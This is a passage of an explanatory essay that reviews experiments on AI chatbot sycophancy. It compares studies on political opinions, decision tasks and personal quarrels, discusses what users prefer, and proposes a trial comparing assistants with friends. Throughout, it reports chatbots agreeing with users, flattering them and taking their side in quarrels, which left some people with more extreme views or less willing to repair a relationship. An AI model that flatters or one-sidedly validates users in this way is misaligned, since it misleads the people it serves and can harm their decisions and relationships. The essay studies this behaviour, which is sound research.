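The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested whether the effects of sycophancy come from the facts a chatbot gives or from its validation. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the agreeing ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeing ones did. Among those that gave no facts, agreeing and disagreeing chatbots did not differ in how extreme they left people's views. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

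Conlon and Schwardmann found much the same in a very different setting. The balance of a chatbot's arguments predicted its effect on choices better than its agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Batista and Griffiths' results with a number puzzle also suggested that one-sided evidence has more influence than compliments. An assistant that lists six facts on the woman's side could therefore influence her more than one that calls her courageous, and she might be less likely to recognise the list as sycophancy. In the political experiments, people regarded the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

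Talking politics with an AI that argues back can also moderate people's views. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants who defended their own side of an issue against an AI moved further towards the other side than participants who did a task without AI (d = 0.43). The AI made no such difference for participants who had to argue the other side, perhaps because they were already making the opposing arguments themselves.

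### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The table puts the main results next to one another, along with what each experiment used for comparison.

| Experiment | Subject | Compared with | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decision tasks | No chat | Choices closer together | Choices unchanged, confidence further apart |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme and more certain |
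| Ibrahim and colleagues | Conflicts | Neutral AI | Not tested | No more blame for the other person |
| Cheng and colleagues | People's own quarrels | Disapproving AI | Not tested | More in the right, less willing to repair |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparison groups. The political experiments included both a disagreeing chatbot and a control group. The agreeing chatbot made people 2.68 points more extreme relative to the control group and 4.96 points (2.68 + 2.28) more extreme relative to the disagreeing chatbot, so nearly half of the larger figure is the effect of disagreement. If quarrels work the same way, disapproval accounts for a good part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how much.

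The experiments also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices that mostly affected people's pay, while the political and quarrel experiments relied mainly on what people said about their opinions and intentions. In the last column of the first table, the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat, but did not widen the gap in choices. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they would have reported that a strongly sycophantic AI pushes people apart.

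Confidence can still matter later. In the tasks, people chose once, within minutes. The woman has to decide again each day whether to ring her sister. If the assistant has made her surer of herself, an objection from her friend next week will do less to change her mind.

An assistant can know less about a quarrel than about a decision task. The task description contained everything relevant to the shared fund, so the chatbot could work out what a person had overlooked. The woman at the birthday dinner doesn't know the most important fact, which is that her sister's car broke down. An assistant could suggest that something might have delayed her sister, but it couldn't tell her about the car. People also have less to defend in the tasks, because they had formed their leanings a moment earlier and had not acted on them, whereas the woman has already made her remark in front of the guests.

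Ordinary assistants may also be more sycophantic about quarrels than about money. In the decision tasks, 38% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised went against the person's leaning. In the quarrel experiments, unmodified models took people's side about as often as the version told to agree, which rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. If opposing arguments moderate people, an ordinary assistant supplies far fewer of them in quarrels, where the woman needs them.

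Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity or self-esteem, and they cite the political and quarrel experiments as signs of this. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary AI advice moderates everyday decisions and does little to political opinions. Its effect on quarrels, compared with no advice, is unknown.

### Do people want more agreement?

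Studies of what users prefer also seem to conflict. In the political experiments, people consistently chose agreeing chatbots over disagreeing ones, and most participants in the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the agreeing version over the neutral and challenging ones. But participants in the decision tasks liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again.

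These results fit together if people like agreement up to a point. The studies that found a demand for sycophancy offered a choice between agreement and something cooler or more critical. In the decision tasks, even the ordinary chatbot agreed with people and flattered them, so they were choosing between a lot of agreement and even more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level of agreement people like best. They add that their result doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy as such. The differences were also tiny. Participants cared much more about which model they got, preferring GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by more than 5 percentage points.

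How an AI agrees probably matters too. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang in which people often recognised excessive flattery. But when an AI shifted its opinion towards theirs in a neutral tone, they often found it more authentic. The instruction to make people feel confident may have made the boosted chatbot's agreement too obvious.

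People also want different things from different conversations. Someone estimating the tax on a bonus needs the right number, not reassurance. Participants in the choice study, by contrast, had been discussing a personal situation. In the decision tasks, people asked for AI help more often when a task was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it was moral. So the finding that users don't want more sycophancy comes from conversations where they had relatively little use for it.

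### The comparison nobody has made

Comparing assistant users with a no-chat group measures the assistant's effect only relative to talking to no one. If the woman would otherwise have called an honest friend, the assistant could still do harm even if it leaves her slightly more moderate than a night alone would have.

No published trial seems to have compared an assistant with people's own friends on the same problem. Researchers could recruit people in the middle of a quarrel who can name the friend they would normally ask. They would record who each person thinks is in the wrong, then randomly assign them to consult the friend, an assistant, both or neither before the next evening. Two weeks later they would ask whether the two sides were speaking, preferably checking with the other side as well. They would need roughly 400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting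 a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the decision tasks.

Some participants would break the rules, since it is hard to stop someone ringing a friend after a row. The researchers could compare the groups as originally assigned, which would understate any differences but not create false ones. Differences among the friends would be a harder problem. An average over honest and loyal friends could hide a large harm for people with honest friends and a benefit for everyone else. To separate these groups, the researchers would have to ask each friend privately, before any conversation, who they thought was in the wrong.
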